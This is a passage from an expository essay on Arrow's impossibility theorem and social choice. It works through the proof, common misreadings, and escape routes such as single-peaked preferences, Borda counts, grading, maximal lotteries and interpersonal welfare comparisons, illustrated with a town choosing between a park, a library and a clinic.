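We first show that power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a group *G* is almost decisive for the park over the library. Take any profile in which every member of *G* prefers the park to the clinic. Without changing how anyone ranks the park against the clinic, rearrange the rankings like this:

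| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Members of *G* | park, library, clinic |
| Everyone else | library, then the park and the clinic in whatever order they had before |

Society prefers the park to the library, because *G* is almost decisive for that pair and everyone else ranks the two the other way. It prefers the library to the clinic by weak Pareto, because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers the park to the clinic. Nobody's ranking of the park against the clinic has changed, so by independence society also prefers the park to the clinic in the original profile. The people outside *G* could have ranked those two in any way, so *G* is decisive for the park over the clinic, not just almost decisive.

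We can replace the other option in the pair by the same method. In any profile where all of *G* prefer the clinic to the library, we can move the park so that the members of *G* rank it between the two and everyone else ranks it below both. Society then prefers the clinic to the park by weak Pareto, and the park to the library because *G* is almost decisive for the park over the library. It therefore prefers the clinic to the library, so *G* is decisive for that pair too.

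We can reach every pair by repeating these replacements. For example, we can go from park over library to park over clinic, then to library over clinic, and then to library over park. So a group that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair.

Next we show that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Divide its members into two parts, *S* and *T*, with at least one person in each, and consider this profile:

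| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Members of *S* | park, library, clinic |
| Members of *T* | library, clinic, park |
| Everyone else | clinic, park, library |

Ann, Ben and Cat had these rankings when their majorities formed a cycle. Feldman and Serrano (2008) point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that Arrow used a similar arrangement in his book, as have many later writers.

Everyone in *S* and *T* prefers the library to the clinic. Together they are decisive, so society has the same preference. The next question is how society ranks the park against the clinic.

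- If society prefers the park to the clinic, *S* has got its way against everybody else. It is almost decisive for that pair and therefore decisive for all pairs.
- If society does not prefer the park to the clinic, it ranks the clinic at least as high as the park. Since the library is above the clinic, the library must be above the park. Only *T* prefers the library to the park, so *T* is decisive.

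Either way, one part is decisive without the other.

By weak Pareto, the group containing everyone is decisive. We can divide it, keep a decisive part, and divide again. With *n* people, we are left with one person after at most *n* − 1 divisions. That person is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator, which contradicts the last condition. ∎

The unrestricted domain allows the specially constructed profiles, and independence extends the results to other profiles. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive at the start and supplies one of the comparisons each time power spreads to a new pair. Both parts of the argument use social ordering, but Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that the spread of power requires only that strict social preference be transitive, while the division of a group requires full transitivity, including ties.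 Non-dictatorship is used only at the end.

The argument also works only if the number of people is finite, because we could keep dividing an infinite group without ever reaching one person. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a different proof with the same limit. The paper calls a profile dictatorial if the social ranking matches somebody's ranking and no one with a different ranking can change it alone. Unanimity and independence make every profile dictatorial, but the same person is guaranteed to dictate in all of them only if the number of people is finite.

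Majority voting among three people illustrates the proof. Any two of them are decisive together, but neither is decisive alone. A transitive rule could not allow this, and majority voting allows it only because it can produce cycles. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that compares all pairs of options and satisfies the conditions other than transitivity will, for some profile, produce a cycle through all the options, however many there are. Such a cycle leaves no best or second-best option.

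### Common misreadings

Under Arrow's definition, a person is a dictator if society prefers one option to another whenever that person does, even if they never give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. He serves on a committee of three that decides by majority. Whenever Zelig prefers one option to another, so does his neighbour, and their two votes carry the decision. Zelig is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he only follows his neighbour and the committee is democratic.

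Zelig's ranking always matches somebody else's, so his committee can't face every possible profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, there are 338 profiles of three options it could face, compared with 2,197 for three people who form their preferences separately. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else disagrees with him, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "dictator". But he still may not control anything. Ann could be the dictator of a philosopher's method for judging what is best without ever having heard of the philosopher.

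Arrow's independence condition compares two profiles over a fixed list of options. People often confuse it with the requirement that adding or removing a candidate should not change the order of the others. Arrow's own writing encouraged the confusion, since nobody's preferences change in his example of the dead candidate. He also criticized the Borda count with a case in which a candidate drops out. Two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out and the three remaining places get 3, 2 and 1 points, *x* and *z* tie with 7 each.

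The club could avoid that tie by crossing out *y* but keeping the original scores, so that *x* would still win by 10 to 8. The scoring method would still violate Arrow's condition, though. If the first two voters had put *y* last instead of second, *x* and *z* would have tied at 10 points each, even though no voter had changed their ranking of *x* against *z*. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow himself confused removing an option with changing where voters rank it.

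The theorem shows that any rule meeting the other conditions fails to produce a transitive ranking for at least one profile, but it does not show how often such profiles come up. Not every vote goes wrong, and Arrow wrote of majority voting that "the paradox need not occur". Some rules, such as the Borda count, never produce a cycle because they always give a transitive ranking, but the Borda count violates independence.

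### Riker and the popular will

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker interpreted Arrow's theorem in 1982 as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. If democracy means government by the will of the people, and no acceptable rule can always derive a coherent will from their preferences, then there may be no such will for the government to carry out.

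Condorcet's example of 60 voters gives some support to this view. If each votes for a favourite, A wins. If they use the Borda count, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, B wins with 129 points to 118 for A and 113 for C. If they first choose between A and B, and the winner then faces C, C wins. Their preferences are the same each time, so it is hard to see which result expresses what they collectively want.

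But this profile has a majority cycle. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, it seems reasonable to say that the people want it, and the theorem doesn't show that such cases are rare. Riker's conclusion also depends on requiring the popular will to satisfy Arrow's conditions. Someone who thinks voters' opinions of Nader are relevant to the choice between Bush and Gore will not accept independence as a test of whether a popular will exists. The theorem undermines the claim that the people have a complete ranking of every policy, but democracy doesn't obviously need one.

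### Does only one profile matter?

The economist Ian Little raised a different objection in 1952. He agreed that the social ranking might change if people's tastes changed, but saw no reason for the new ranking to be related to the old one. In his words, we would have "a new world and a new order". Paul Samuelson, who had developed the idea of a social welfare function with Abram Bergson before Arrow, argued similarly that an ethical judge needs a social ranking only for the preferences people actually have, which make up a single profile.

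If Little and Samuelson were right, the theorem would not apply to ethical judgement, because independence restricts only a judge who compares two profiles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen and others took the disagreement to be about whether a judge's answers for different profiles must be coordinated. It is not really about how many profiles a rule can handle, since Samuelson allowed that the one profile could be any profile.

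In the 1970s several economists, including Robert Parks, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered the objection by proving similar theorems for a single fixed profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires society to rank *w* against *z* the same way it ranks *x* against *y* whenever every person does.

Feldman and Serrano give a very short proof for two people, which needs only the one profile of rankings that produced the contradiction for Ann and Ben. If society sides with Ann in one disagreement, neutrality requires it to side with her in all of them, and the same goes for Ben. If it sides with neither, every disagreement is a tie, which we have seen is impossible. So Ann or Ben must be a dictator.

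For larger groups, the result requires a stronger form of neutrality and sufficiently varied preferences. Parks's theorem required at least 27 options for three people, while Feldman and Serrano's version can work with three options. A dictator in a single profile can be harmless. If three members of a five-member committee have identical rankings and the committee votes by majority, all three are dictators by definition. Feldman and Serrano's requirement of varied preferences excludes this case.

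Samuelson was not persuaded, and called neutrality "abhorrent from an ethical viewpoint". He imagined two hungry people, the first of whom has a box of 100 chocolates. Many people would say it would be better to give one chocolate to the second person. The first person would object and the second would welcome it, but their preferences would be the same if we proposed to move all 100. Neutrality therefore implies that if moving one chocolate is an improvement, so is moving all of them.

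Feldman and Serrano reply that society could avoid this result by treating every division of the chocolates as equally good. That is consistent, but it gives up the judgement Samuelson wanted to make, that the first person should share even one chocolate. They also point out that majority voting is neutral, as is any other method that counts preferences without weighing their strength. This is a good defence of neutrality for ballots, but it is less convincing for an ethical judge, who can see who has the chocolates and has no obvious reason to ignore that.

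Arrow's independence condition is weaker than neutrality. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a judge approves of giving some of Peter's money to Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that independence alone would allow the same judge to oppose the transfer if Paul were the rich one, even though each man would still prefer more money for himself. But the proof shows that Arrow's other conditions remove most of this freedom. If Peter and Paul are the whole society, letting Paul's preference prevail over Peter's in one comparison makes Paul decisive in every comparison, so the judge can't favour Paul when he is poor without also favouring him when he is rich.

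Cases like this support Sen's reading of the theorem, that rankings contain too little information for a good social judgement. Here the rankings show that Paul wants the money and Peter wants to keep it, but not which of them needs it more. Arrow observed that his conditions together exclude comparisons of different people's welfare, and he restated the theorem as a result about what follows from excluding them. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that Arrow should never have imposed independence on an ethical method. He blames the influence of logical positivism, and thinks that treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox led many economists to give up on welfare theory unnecessarily.

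In 1950 Arrow still held that comparisons of welfare between people had no meaning, so he tried to avoid the impossibility by dropping the requirement that a rule work for a wide range of preferences, while keeping his other conditions. A social ranking would then be possible only if people's values were similar enough to rule out the sets of rankings that cause the problem.

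## Which of Arrow's conditions can be given up, and what does each choice cost?

People's values can be similar enough to avoid the impossibility even when they want quite different things. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black had already described a pattern of preferences under which majority voting always produces a transitive ranking. One option is to restrict the domain to such a pattern. A society could also accept a looser kind of social ranking, give up independence, collect grades instead of rankings, or let a lottery decide. None of these options requires comparing how well off people are. Few people want to give up weak Pareto or non-dictatorship, since that would allow the fixed religious code and the rule that copies Ann again.

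### Preferences with a single peak

Suppose the town has chosen the park, and five residents must decide whether to spend $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000 on it. A resident's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite amount and likes the others less and less as they get further from it in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if everyone's preferences have this shape under the same ordering of the options, even if the residents have different favourites.

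Suppose their favourites are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $50,000. The median, $30,000, beats any larger amount because the three residents whose favourites are $30,000 or less vote for it. It beats any smaller amount because the three whose favourites are $30,000 or more vote for it. The same argument proves Black's theorem that the median voter's favourite beats every other option if the number of voters is odd and the profile is single-peaked. If nobody is indifferent between any two amounts, we can delete the winner and repeat the argument, because preferences among the remaining amounts are still single-peaked. This gives a second place, then a third, and so on, so there can't be a cycle.

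On this domain, majority voting meets Arrow's other four conditions, provided that nobody is the median voter in every admissible profile. With an even number of voters, however, ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. Suppose one of two residents ranks a medium budget first, then high, then low, and the other ranks them low, medium, high. The low budget ties with both of the others, yet both residents prefer medium to high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy by the economist Hervé Moulin, who made the number of voters odd by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking.

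No way of arranging the park, the library and the clinic in a line makes Ann, Ben and Cat's rankings all single-peaked. If they were single-peaked, nobody would rank the middle option last, but each building is somebody's last choice. The same is true of the three divisions of a dollar that formed a majority cycle among three selfish players. Single-peaked preferences are plausible when people disagree about how much of something to have, but much less so when they disagree about who should get it, which is where an ethical judge most needs help.

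### Can discussion produce single peaks?

Several political theorists have suggested that discussion could bring preferences closer to this pattern. People discussing energy policy, for example, might come to see coal, gas and wind as points on a scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, even if they still disagree about which point is best.

List, Luskin and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then interview them again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy, and participants ranked three to five options on each.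 The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked in one common arrangement of the options. If nobody reports ties, this share can't fall below two thirds with three options or one third with four.

The share rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. On the three issues that had already received the most public attention, the average did not rise. On the British monarchy, the share was 0.65 both before and after, about as low as the measure can go for that issue. The share rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more about the issue at the end, compared with 0.05 among those who knew less. An index of agreement about first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants were not simply converging on the same answer.

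In New Haven, half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the gain on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it, which is good evidence that the discussion itself had an effect. But even afterward, a fifth of the rankings did not fit the common pattern, so a town could not rely on Black's theorem. Discussion also did not produce a winner where there had been none, because on all thirteen issues some option already beat or tied with every other before anyone met. It did change which option that was on eight of the issues.

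Discussion may also create intransitive group preferences instead of removing them. In computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), it tended to do so when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### A looser social ranking

Arrow required social indifference, as well as social preference, to be transitive. That requirement caused the contradiction in the two-person example, where the town preferred the park to the library but had to rank the clinic level with both. Sen showed in 1969 that some rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions if only strict preference has to be transitive, a weaker requirement called "quasi-transitivity".

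Under his rule, society prefers one option to another if at least one person does and nobody prefers the reverse. Otherwise the two tie. The ranking that was contradictory for Ann and Ben is now acceptable. It also meets the requirement Arrow later used to justify transitivity, that the outcome should not depend on the path taken to it. The political economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that quasi-transitivity is enough to guarantee this. If the town first chooses between the park and the library, the park wins and then ties with the clinic. If it starts with the library and the clinic, they tie and both advance, the park eliminates the library, and the park and clinic tie again.

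With Ann, Ben and Cat, all three buildings tie, which shows the rule's weakness. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) proves a result he found in 1969, that no quasi-transitive rule that meets Arrow's other conditions can do much better. Every such rule creates what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", a group that gets its way whenever all its members have the same strict preference. Each member can also prevent society from preferring the opposite of what he or she prefers.

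The proof reuses part of Arrow's. A group that gets its way on one pair against everybody else is still decisive on every pair, because that step used only the transitivity of strict preference. Now suppose that two groups, *G* and *H*, are both decisive, and consider this profile:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| People in both groups | park, library, clinic |
| People only in *G* | clinic, park, library |
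| People only in *H* | library, clinic, park |
| Everyone else | clinic, library, park |

Everyone in *G* prefers the park to the library, and everyone in *H* prefers the library to the clinic. Society therefore has both preferences, so it must prefer the park to the clinic. Only the people in both groups share that last preference, so they are decisive by themselves. (There must be at least one such person, or society would be contradicting a unanimous preference.) Repeating this step leads to a smallest decisive group, the oligarchy, which is contained in all the others.

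To see why each member has a veto, suppose Ann is a member and prefers the park to the library, but society prefers the library. Move the clinic between the two in Ann's ranking and to the top of everyone else's. By independence, society still prefers the library to the park. Everybody prefers the clinic to the library, so society must too, and hence must prefer the clinic to the park. Only Ann prefers the park to the clinic, so everyone except Ann forms a decisive group. This contradicts the fact that every decisive group contains the whole oligarchy, including Ann.

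An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If the rule must treat people equally, everyone belongs to the oligarchy, and a single objection blocks any social preference. This avoids contradiction by leaving nearly every real dispute unresolved.

In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard questions the need for a fixed social ranking. Arrow wanted preferences about unavailable options to make no difference, but he also wanted one social ranking to govern every choice, whatever options were available. Gibbard argues that the reasons for the first demand undermine the second. A committee that only has to choose may therefore not need a fixed ranking, but a judge who says that the park is better than the library presumably doesn't mean that it is better only while the clinic is available.

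### Using more of each ranking

If society gives up independence, it can keep a full social ranking for every profile. The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count, which gives 1 point for last place and one more for each place above it. An option's score equals the total votes it would get in separate contests against each rival, plus one point per voter. In Condorcet's example, B gets 27 votes against A and 42 against C, and adding one point for each of the 60 voters gives the 129 points it scored earlier.

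The earlier example of Ann moving the library to the bottom of her list looked like a trick. But people can also change their rankings sincerely. Suppose five residents have these preferences:

| Residents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | park, library, clinic, playground |
| 2 | library, clinic, playground, park |

The library wins with 17 points to the park's 14. Now suppose the two residents in the second row move the park from last place to second. The park then wins by 18 to 17, although all five residents still rank it against the library as before. Independence forbids this change of winner, but it seems reasonable because the two residents now like the park better than they did.

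There is also a serious argument against the Borda count. In the table, three of the five residents put the park first, so it would beat the library if those were the only options. The library wins because somebody added a clinic and a playground that end up third and fourth. Voters can similarly exploit the count by insincerely ranking a strong rival last. So a town that adopts the Borda count must guard the list of options. A judge who knows people's true rankings need not worry about insincere ones, but would still have to explain why listing the playground affects whether the library is better than the park.

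Mackie's complaint about the 2000 election was that independence excludes options that are relevant in the ordinary sense. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with baskets of fruit. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Ben has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. If both care only about their own fruit, Ann will always want an apple and an orange moved from Ben's basket to hers, and Ben will always oppose it. But depending on their tastes, the transfer might create envy or remove it. Someone who wants to avoid envy would therefore oppose the transfer in the first case and favour it in the second. Independence doesn't allow this, because Ann and Ben rank the two divisions the same way in both cases.

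To detect envy, we need to know how each person ranks each of the two divisions against the same division with the baskets swapped. This requires only each person's rankings, not a comparison of Ann's welfare with Ben's. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, under which the social ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person considers exactly as good as either of them. I find it hard to see why an ethical judge should refuse this information.

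The economist Eric Maskin has proposed another weakening, which he used to single out the Borda count. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes his condition as also letting the social ranking of two options depend on how many other options each voter places between them, as a sign of how strong that voter's preference is.

In the example of the five residents, the number of options ranked between the library and the park fell from two to none, so Maskin's condition allows the result to change. But that number is a poor measure of how strongly residents prefer one to the other if it depends on who wrote the list of options.

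Sana and colleagues also measured how far common rules depart from Arrow's conditions, not just whether they ever do. For the first score, they remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule, and count the swaps of adjacent candidates needed to turn the old order of the remaining candidates into the new one. A score of 1 means that removing a candidate never reorders the rest, and 0 means that it always reverses them. The second score is based on the pair of candidates whose final order has the least support among voters. It is 1 if no pair is ranked against the preference of a majority, and 0 if some pair is ranked against the preference of every voter.

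Of five rules applied to the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count most often scored highest on both measures. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 0.93 on the first measure and 1.00 on the second. Ranking candidates by first-place votes alone scored 0.80 and 0.44. The transferable vote that Scotland uses, which eliminates weak candidates and passes on their votes, scored 0.73 and 0.44. A score of 0.44 on the second measure means only about 31% of voters agreed with the order of at least one pair of candidates.

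These results can help someone choose a ballot, but the scores don't quite measure Arrow's conditions. The first score tests the effect of removing candidates, though a perfect score in every possible election would guarantee independence. The second rewards agreement with majorities, which is much more than weak Pareto requires. Sana and colleagues warn that stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with other aims, such as giving sizeable minorities some representation.

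### Grades instead of rankings

Voters could instead grade each option on a common scale, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. Median grading then ranks the options by their middle grades. Here are grades that match Ann, Ben and Cat's original rankings:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | excellent | good | terrible |
| Ben | terrible | good | poor |
| Cat | acceptable | poor | excellent |
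| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

The library comes first, then the park, then the clinic. With an odd number of people, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. In particular, the order of two options depends only on the grades of those two. A majority can still lose, as Ann and Cat do here when they both prefer the park to the library but the library ranks higher.

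Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed this use of grades in 2007 and developed a more refined version called majority judgment. Arrow came to accept that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading, which he said in a 2012 interview "changes the nature of voting".

Balinski and Laraki insist that voters share a common language of grades. Suppose Ann is a harsher marker and uses "poor" for what the others would call "good". Her ranking is the same, but the library's median falls to "poor" and the park wins. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again. Hotel guests may use five stars in roughly the same way, but it is less clear that people with different moral views mean the same thing by a "good"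 use of public land. Median grading avoids Arrow's theorem only by treating different people's grades as comparable, though it doesn't compare their welfare.

### Lotteries as results

A rule could also return a lottery over the options. To find a suitable one, imagine a game in which two players each name a building. The first player's payoff is the number of residents who prefer her building to her opponent's, minus the number who prefer his. For Ann, Ben and Cat, the payoffs are:

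| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Library | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinic | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game with the same structure as rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the first player names the park, library and clinic with probabilities *p*, *l* and *c*. Her average payoff is *c* − *l* against the park, *p* − *c* against the library, and *l* − *p* against the clinic. These add up to zero, so if none is negative, all must be zero, and each probability is one third.

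In general, let *M*(*x*, *y*) be the number of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that gives each option *x* a probability *p*(*x*) is a maximal lottery if

Σₓ *p*(*x*) · *M*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0 for every option *y*.

No option has a majority over this lottery on average. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the lottery gives A a 60% chance, B 25% and C 15%, although both Condorcet's own method and the Borda count elect B. A has the largest chance because, in a cycle of three, each candidate's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, and B's victory over C was the largest.

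Under maximal lotteries, an option that beats every other by a majority wins with certainty. In the earlier table of five residents, the park would win however many playgrounds somebody added to the list. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that, given a few technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule, with or without chance, that meets two demands. First, if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too. Second, if somebody adds near-copies of one option, the chances of the others must stay the same, and the copies must divide that option's chance as they would in a vote among themselves. The original theorem dealt with fractions of an electorate, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to finite numbers of voters.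 They also note that an odd number of voters always gives exactly one maximal lottery.

The majority cycle is still there, so society has given up a transitive ranking of the buildings and has only a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can't represent this kind of social preference either. As *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains, the theory behind such preferences assigns a number to each pair of lotteries, and that number is a difference between two utilities only if the independence axiom for lotteries holds. It can't hold here, because the park's utility would have to be higher than the library's, the library's higher than the clinic's, and the clinic's higher than the park's.

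Chance would probably play a small part in practice. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most political elections have an option that beats all the others. They think a lottery would be highly controversial for electing an American president but quite acceptable to colleagues choosing a place for lunch every day. The probabilities can also be treated as shares of time or money. This suits a budget better than a building project, because a third of a clinic may be of little use.

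There are good reasons to use a draw as a procedure when Ann, Ben and Cat have equal claims and their votes leave no winner, but "one third each" is harder to regard as an ethical judgement about the buildings. If the draw selects the park, Ben and Cat will still prefer the clinic, and the draw won't have made the park any better. The equal chances also don't show that the three buildings are equally good, because the chances depend only on three majorities of 2 to 1. They would be the same if Cat were seriously ill and lived hours from the nearest doctor, while Ann and Ben hardly minded what the town built.

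## Does comparing people's welfare remove the impossibility?

A rule can take account of how ill Cat is only if its inputs include how well off each resident would be with each building, and a ranking doesn't show this. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen extended Arrow's framework to include this information. Each person *i* has a welfare function *W*ᵢ, which assigns a number *W*ᵢ(*x*) to every option *x*. A social welfare functional is an aggregation rule that takes a profile of welfare functions, one for each person, and returns a social ranking.

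Suppose the three residents have these welfare functions, which fit their original rankings:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule ranks options by total welfare, so the park comes first. The maximin rule ranks them by the welfare of whoever is worst off. It puts the library first, because the worst-off person there is Cat with 3, compared with Ben with 2 for the park and Ann with 1 for the clinic.

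Both rules produce a complete and transitive ranking from every possible table, and they rank one building above another whenever everyone does. They compare two buildings using only people's welfare under those two, and neither rule always follows the same person's ranking. So both meet Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare functions. But they are useful only if it makes sense to add Ann's 9 to Ben's 2, or to say that Cat's 3 is higher than Ben's 2.

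### What the numbers may mean

Sen recognised that different numbers can give the same information about welfare, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can about temperature. An assumption about measurement specifies which changes of scale preserve this information, and the rule must give the same ranking after any of them. The table below lists the main assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In it, φ is any increasing function, *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. A subscript *i* means the change may differ from person to person.

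| Assumption | *W*ᵢ may become | Meaningful comparisons between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(*W*ᵢ) | none |
| Cardinal, no comparison | *a*ᵢ*W*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | none |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(*W*ᵢ) | who is better off |
| Cardinal, comparable units | *aW*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | who gains more |
| Cardinal, full comparison | *aW*ᵢ + *b* | who is better off and who gains more |
| Ratio scale, full comparison | *aW*ᵢ | both of these, and how many times better off one person is than another |

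Arrow's theorem covers the first row. The second row adds cardinal information about the intensity of each person's preferences, but we may still change one person's unit without changing anyone else's. Doing so can change the winner even though nobody's life has changed. If we triple Ben's numbers, the totals for the park, library and clinic become 19, 26 and 21, so the library wins. If we triple Cat's instead, they become 23, 20 and 29, and the clinic wins. Tripling Ben's numbers also changes the maximin winner from the library to the park, whose lowest figure is then 4.

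Sen proved that in the second row, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is a dictatorship. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert 2004) gives a short proof. By independence, a rule that compares the park with the library may use only people's welfare with those two. Ann's numbers for them are 9 and 5. Suppose we stretch her scale unevenly, keeping the order but turning these numbers into 21 and 1. Multiplying both by 5 and subtracting 24 gives the same result, and the second row allows that change. For any two numbers and any change that keeps their order, we can find a change of unit and zero that has the same effect on both. A rule that must ignore changes of unit and zero must therefore ignore every change that keeps the order. It can then use only the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

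Preference intensities alone don't remove the impossibility, because comparing two differences in Ann's welfare takes at least three options, and independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only information about those two. Nash's bargaining solution can use intensities without comparing welfare between people because it always includes a further option, the disagreement point.

### Comparing units

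Suppose now that we can compare gains and losses between people, but not their levels of welfare. We may then, for example, add 10 to all of Ann's numbers and leave everyone else's unchanged. Every total rises by 10, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. The maximin ranking changes, because Ann is no longer the worst off with the clinic, and the clinic's lowest figure rises from 1 to 4.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the utilitarian rule is the only one that works here, given independence and two further conditions. The strong Pareto principle requires that an option be better if somebody gains and nobody loses, and equally good if everyone's welfare is the same. Anonymity requires that it make no difference which person has which welfare function.

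The park and the library show how such a proof can work. Imagine a slightly better library that gives Cat 4 instead of 3, so that its total is 15, the same as the park's. Anonymity lets us list each option's numbers from lowest to highest, without regard to whose they are:

- Park: 2, 4, 9. Better library: 4, 5, 6.
- Subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists, which amounts to moving people's zeros. This leaves 0, 0, 3 and 2, 1, 0.
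- Put these in order again, as 0, 0, 3 and 0, 1, 2, and subtract again. This leaves 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0.

The two lists now contain the same numbers, so the park and the better library are equally good. The better library beats the original one by the strong Pareto principle, so the park does too. The same procedure works for any two options with equal totals.

Anonymity makes the rule give everyone's welfare equal weight, but the resulting utilitarian rule still ignores how welfare is distributed. It would take 1 unit of welfare from Ben, who has 2, to give slightly more than 1 to Ann, who has 9. In practice it often favours the poor, because an extra dollar usually raises a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's.

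### Comparing levels

If we can compare levels but not gains, we may square everyone's numbers, since squaring keeps them in the same order. The lowest figures become 4, 9 and 1, and maximin still puts the library first. But the totals become 101, 70 and 81, so the clinic overtakes the library in the utilitarian ranking.

A rule that uses only levels can't weigh a large loss against a small gain. Suppose that Ben is worse off than Ann both before and after a change that helps him and hurts her. The four levels come in the same order whether he gains 1 and she loses 8 or he gains 8 and she loses 1, so the rule must treat the two cases alike. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if the rule also meets a condition called separability, under which people whose welfare is the same under every option don't affect the ranking, then either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict of this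 kind or the better-off person does.

If the worse-off person always wins, the rule is leximin, which is maximin with a way to break ties. If the worst-off people in two options are equally well off, leximin compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. For example, if Ben's welfare with the park rose to 3, the park and library would tie on their lowest figures, but the library would win because its second-lowest figure is 5 and the park's is 4. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a rule of this form in his theory of justice, but he applied it to general-purpose resources such as income, which he called primary goods, not to welfare. If the better-off person always wins, the rule is leximax, which compares the best-off people first. D'Aspremont and Gevers excluded leximax with a condition of minimal equity.

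Leximin has an obvious cost. It would raise one person from 3 to 3.1 even if a million others fell from 9 to 4.

A poverty line would also be enough to escape Arrow's result, without any other comparison of people's welfare. A head-count rule prefers the option that leaves fewer people below the line, and one designated person's preferences settle ties. If the line is at 2.5, the library leaves nobody below it, while the park and the clinic each leave one person below it, so the rule chooses the library. Sen objected to this measure of poverty because a count ignores how far below the line people are.

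### Comparing both

Even if we can compare both levels and gains in welfare, very few more rules become available. In *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, Gevers and Deschamps (1978) proved that with such comparisons and at least three people, any rule that meets the strong Pareto principle, anonymity, independence, separability and minimal equity is either leximin or of a utilitarian type. Under a rule of a utilitarian type, the option with the larger total welfare always wins, though something else may break ties.

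This leaves almost no room for a compromise between total welfare and the position of the worst off. The result depends heavily on separability, which requires that the welfare of unaffected people not influence the ranking. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, gives a reason to doubt this requirement. Consider four people whose welfare could be (10, 20, 90, 100) or (8, 30, 90, 100), so that the choice doesn't affect the last two. A judge who wants to help the worst off might prefer the first option. Now suppose the unaffected people have 1 and 0 instead of 90 and 100. The first person is no longer the worst off, and the second person's gain of 10 might well outweigh the first person's loss of 2. Separability requires the judge to rank the two options the same way in both cases.

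Without separability, a rule can give the most weight to the worst-off person, less to the next, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the park scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 9 = 23, the library 25 and the clinic 19. Sakamoto replaces separability with a weaker condition and obtains a family of rules that includes both these rank-weighted sums and leximin.

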